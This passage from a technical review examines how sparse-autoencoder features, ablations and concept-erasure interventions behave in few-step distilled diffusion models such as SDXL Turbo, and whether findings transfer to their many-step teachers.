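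They then built a benchmark that transfers features from one image to another. Two runs share their starting noise, and their prompts differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". A segmentation network marks the animal in each image. They rank features by their share of all activation inside the pig's mask minus their share inside the bunny's, a score like Cywiński and Deja's. They then rerun the bunny prompt while adding the top-ranked features and subtracting the bottom-ranked ones. CLIP similarity to the pig prompt measures whether the transfer worked, and LPIPS distance from the original bunny image measures how much the image changed.

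They compared SAE features with individual neurons and with steering, which transfers the whole activation vector instead of selected features. At the same LPIPS distance, SAE features gave a higher CLIP similarity than either alternative in eight of nine edit categories. Steering was also very effective, so much of the benefit comes from intervening in the right blocks and locations. They checked 50 prompt pairs per category and kept only the 296 of 450 where both images showed the relevant content and the segmentation worked, so the results apply to prompts that the model already handles well.

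The exception was deletion, because the deleted object often moved elsewhere in the image. The researchers had subtracted its features only inside its mask and added background features there. Unlike the GANs that Bau and colleagues dissected, SDXL Turbo has a prompt that still names the object, and other blocks that use the prompt may place the object outside the mask. Subtracting the object's features at every location would test this explanation.

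The benchmark used the four-step version of SDXL Turbo with dictionaries from the one-step version, so the features evidently work beyond the setting they came from. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Concept Acupuncturist*. To erase a concept, they find the block and features most strongly associated with it, reverse those features' activations, and fine-tune the block to produce the altered output by itself. They did this using one-step generations, then tested the model with one and four steps. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier did not find the concept, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes.

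| Model | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL Turbo | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned block | 80.0% | 69.1% |
| SAE features suppressed during generation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

The fine-tuned block raised the rate at which the classifier missed the concept by an average of 62 percentage points over the original model with one step and 64 with four. The block's miss rate was lower with four steps than with one, but so was the original model's. From one step to four, the gain fell from 83 to 70 points for churches and rose from 38 to 55 for Van Gogh's style. Suppressing features during generation, using Xiahou and colleagues' version of Cywiński and Deja's SAeUron method, gained 26 points with one step and 17 with four.

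Even in one-step generation, a concept does not always correspond to one feature. Suppressing a single feature removed nudity, but none of the five features most active for churches was enough to remove a church when suppressed on its own. The fine-tuned model also sometimes omitted the whole person when it was only meant to omit nudity. Studies of GANs ran into the same problems.

### How much of an early change survives four steps

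Lee and colleagues made the most direct measurement in a study of removing objects from photographs. Sampling starts from the photograph with heavy noise added and uses an empty prompt. After each step, the software restores everything outside the object's mask from the photograph. At the first step, the researchers moved the clean prediction inside the mask a tenth of the way towards a real photograph of the same scene without the object, then let the run continue without further changes. They divided the displacement of the finished latent by the displacement of the state entering the second step to get the survival ratio defined earlier.

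SDXL Turbo with four steps enlarged the change (median ratio 1.38), while SDXL with 50 steps removed most of it (median ratio 0.30). The size of the push did not affect the ratio.

The two runs differ even more relative to the change in the clean prediction. In the four-step run, the noise level falls from 14.6 to 4.1 at the first step, so the sampler moves the state by 72% of that change. In the 50-step run, it moves the state by only about 11%. Multiplying these fractions by the survival ratios gives 0.99 for the four-step run and 0.03 for the 50-step run. For a one-step generator, the product is exactly 1, so for this push, four-step SDXL Turbo behaves almost like a one-step model.

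The experiment pushed the latent towards a realistic background instead of ablating a unit. Later steps are unlikely to undo such a push, whereas ablating a unit may move the latent towards something no photograph would show. The experiment also measured only the region inside the mask.

#### Two changes of equal size

As described earlier, the same study compared blocking attention to the object with directly changing the clean prediction. The comparison shows how much the direction of a change matters. The direct change moves the prediction towards a background estimated from the rest of the photograph. The researchers scored both interventions by how far the finished image had moved from the original object (0) towards the true background (1).

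| Noise level at the altered step | Attention blocked, SDXL Turbo | Direct change, SDXL Turbo | Attention blocked, SDXL-Lightning | Direct change, SDXL-Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| 4.1 | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| 1.6 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 0.7 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.046 |

In SDXL Turbo, blocking attention at the first step had no statistically significant effect, although it altered 70 layers at once. The direct change moved the image 2.5% of the way to the true background. SDXL-Lightning is also distilled from SDXL, but blocking attention at its first step did have an effect, so two models distilled from the same teacher can respond differently to the same intervention.

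Lee and colleagues describe the first-step result as no measurable effect on the final image, but their score measures only movement towards the background. A random change of equal size also scored about zero, though it may well have altered the image in other ways. Blocking attention could also have made a lasting change unrelated to removing the object. Measuring the total distance between the finished images would show whether later steps erased the change or whether it persisted in a direction the score does not measure.

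#### Distilled weights and fewer steps

SDXL Turbo and the 50-step model differ in both their parameters and their number of steps. When Lee and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo with more steps, the effect of the direct change at the first step fell from 0.025 to 0.012 with 8 steps and 0.006 with 16. Part of this drop comes from the sampler, because under these models' standard noise schedule the weight of the first clean prediction falls from 0.72 to about 0.50 and 0.30. But with 16 steps the effect fell by more than three quarters and the weight by less than 60%, so the additional steps probably also corrected more of the change.

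When the original SDXL weights were run with four steps, both interventions had an effect of about 0.009, so the short schedule alone did not reproduce the difference seen in the students. These tests can't cleanly separate the influence of the weights from that of the schedule, because neither model normally runs this way and the size of the intervention depended on each model's response to blocked attention.

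### Differences between the steps of a four-step model

Researchers still have to choose when to intervene in a four-step model. In FLUX.1[schnell], for instance, Mazur and colleagues could remove cats by suppressing text features at the first two steps but not at the last two.

*Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) compares the clean image predicted at each step with the finished image. In distilled versions of SDXL, the first prediction already had much of the final structure. SDXL itself needed about 30% of its steps to reach a similar point.

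To test whether the first step makes the student's images less varied, they had SDXL perform that step and a four-step student do the rest. They measured variety by the average perceptual distance between 100 images of the same prompt. Over five prompts, it was 0.337 for SDXL, 0.264 for the student and 0.350 for the combination, so the first step does influence variety. Because the student's images vary less, 100 of its seeds cover fewer arrangements of a scene than 100 of its teacher's. An attribution study will therefore often benefit more from extra prompts than from extra seeds.

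However, later steps can still replace an object that appears in the first clean prediction if the intervention is strong enough. Lee and colleagues tested stronger corrections towards the background while blocking attention at every step. They measured how closely the result matched the true background using peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer. Correcting only the first step gave 16.85 decibels, while correcting only the second and third gave 18.74, practically the same as correcting all three (18.75).

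### From steps to layers

Even with fewer steps, researchers must still choose which layer to study. In SDXL Turbo, the four blocks that Surkov and colleagues analysed have different roles, and their order resembles that of the steps in slower models. Ablating the first block changed the composition, including the size and orientation of objects. The role of the second was unclear. The third added local details, and ablating the fourth mainly removed colours and textures. The researchers offer this as a preliminary hypothesis, and note that other studies had found that composition emerges before material and style during denoising.

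Their benchmark partly supports the hypothesis. The features selected for edits to colour, material, background and style came mostly from the last block, and those for the other categories mostly from the block before it. Few came from the composition block, even though interventions there had strong effects in individual examples. Perhaps the edits rarely required composition features, because the two images in each pair share their starting noise and most of their prompt, and so often have similar compositions.

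As in a GAN, these differences between layers do not bias the average causal effect measured in a one-step model, because the finished image includes whatever the later layers do to a change. Explaining the effect is harder. One-step generation rules out correction by later steps, but the researcher still needs to test for compensation and alternative routes.

### Whether a student's units work the same way in its teacher

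Distilled models would be especially useful if a researcher could find units in the student and apply the results to the teacher. The evidence that results transfer is stronger for what features represent than for how strongly or when they act.

Surkov and colleagues found that their one-step dictionaries also fit many-step SDXL, where the set of active features soon stabilised across steps. In the examples they show, they could also change SDXL's images with the same features. When they intervened during five-step windows of a 25-step run, features from the last block began to take effect later than features from the composition block, a difference that can't be observed in a one-step student. The intervention may also need adjustment for SDXL because it uses guidance, and adding a feature to both guidance passes can cancel its effect.

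Surkov and colleagues report a similar transfer for FLUX. They trained a dictionary on layer 18 of FLUX.1[schnell], run for one step, and used its features in FLUX.1[dev], run for 25 steps. To get good results, they added a feature to the output of layer 18 and every layer after it. The features changed the images as intended in the examples, but we can learn little from this about what a feature does in layer 18 alone, because the intervention changed so many layers.

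#### Transferring trained controls

Gandikota and Bau tested whether small sets of additional weights that make a model produce a particular attribute or style transfer to distilled models. They trained six of these on SDXL, four to control age, smiling, muscularity and a Lego look, and two to produce watercolour and crayon styles. They then added them unchanged to four students made with different distillation methods and measured success by the percentage increase in CLIP score.

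The average increase was 29% in SDXL and between 25% and 30% in the students. Individual controls varied more. For example, the smiling control raised the score by 20% in SDXL, 14% in SDXL-Lightning and 34% in SDXL Turbo. The results have no uncertainty intervals, so some of the variation may be noise. Transfer from student to teacher matters more here, but Gandikota and Bau show only example images of it, and they left out one student because training the controls on it was difficult.

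They conclude that distillation preserves concept representations. The experiment supports this for the network as a whole, because added weights that work in SDXL also work in its students. It does not show that a given channel has the same effect in both, because each control changes many weights and could still work if distillation had altered any one channel's contribution.

#### Properties that distillation changes

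Mu measured how 23 models, including 18 students, respond to disturbances of the network's input and output at every step. In the two model families that allowed a comparison, adversarially distilled four-step students responded less selectively to a constant shift of the output, compared with added noise or rescaling, than students made by other methods. A different pattern, in the response to disturbed inputs, appeared in both the flow-matching teachers and their adversarial students. So a student may inherit some of the teacher's sensitivities and lose others. These disturbances affect whole tensors, not units, and the intervals do not include variation between seeds. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a survival ratio from SDXL Turbo holds for students trained with another objective.

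If a student turns the same starting noise into the same image as its teacher, a researcher can compare the effects of an ablation in the two models image by image. Otherwise, only averages are comparable. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) studied one-step students trained by distribution matching on handwritten digits. These students often kept the teacher's pairing of noise and image, although their objective did not require it, and they did so more when the teacher had trained longer. A measure that is lower when more pairings survive fell from 1.05 for a teacher trained for 1,024 iterations to 0.037 for one trained for 8,192.

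Zheng and Yang argue that students and many-step teachers tend to produce different images. With the same 50,000 seeds, the Fréchet inception distance between a one-step student and a two-step teacher was 1.78, and it was larger for teachers with more steps. This distance compares collections of images, so it can't show how often the two models produce different images from the same seed. An attribution study can check this most simply by generating images from the same seeds with both models and comparing each pair.

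#### Testing the transfer of a unit

Zheng and Yang's frozen networks would allow a stricter test. Their student keeps the convolutional weights of the diffusion model it came from, so a channel has the same incoming weights in both models, and only its inputs and the remaining layers differ. Ablating the same channels in both would show how similar their effects are. Freezing the convolutional layers worked with a GAN objective but poorly with consistency distillation, which suggests that copying a teacher requires larger changes to those layers.

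There also seems to be no published unit study of a one-step diffusion-type generator trained from scratch. Such a study would help show whether the features in SDXL Turbo are typical of one-step generation or inherited from its many-step teacher.

Given an existing student and teacher, a researcher could ablate 20 units with large effects in the student and 20 with small ones, then repeat the ablations at every step of the teacher. With 100 prompt–seed pairs, 50 steps and guidance, this takes about 400,000 passes, or less than six hours at the speed assumed earlier. The test includes units with small effects because some units may influence the image only in the teacher. If the two sets of effects agree, it is reasonable to search for further units in the student, though the researcher would still have to find the teacher's intervention windows by testing the teacher.
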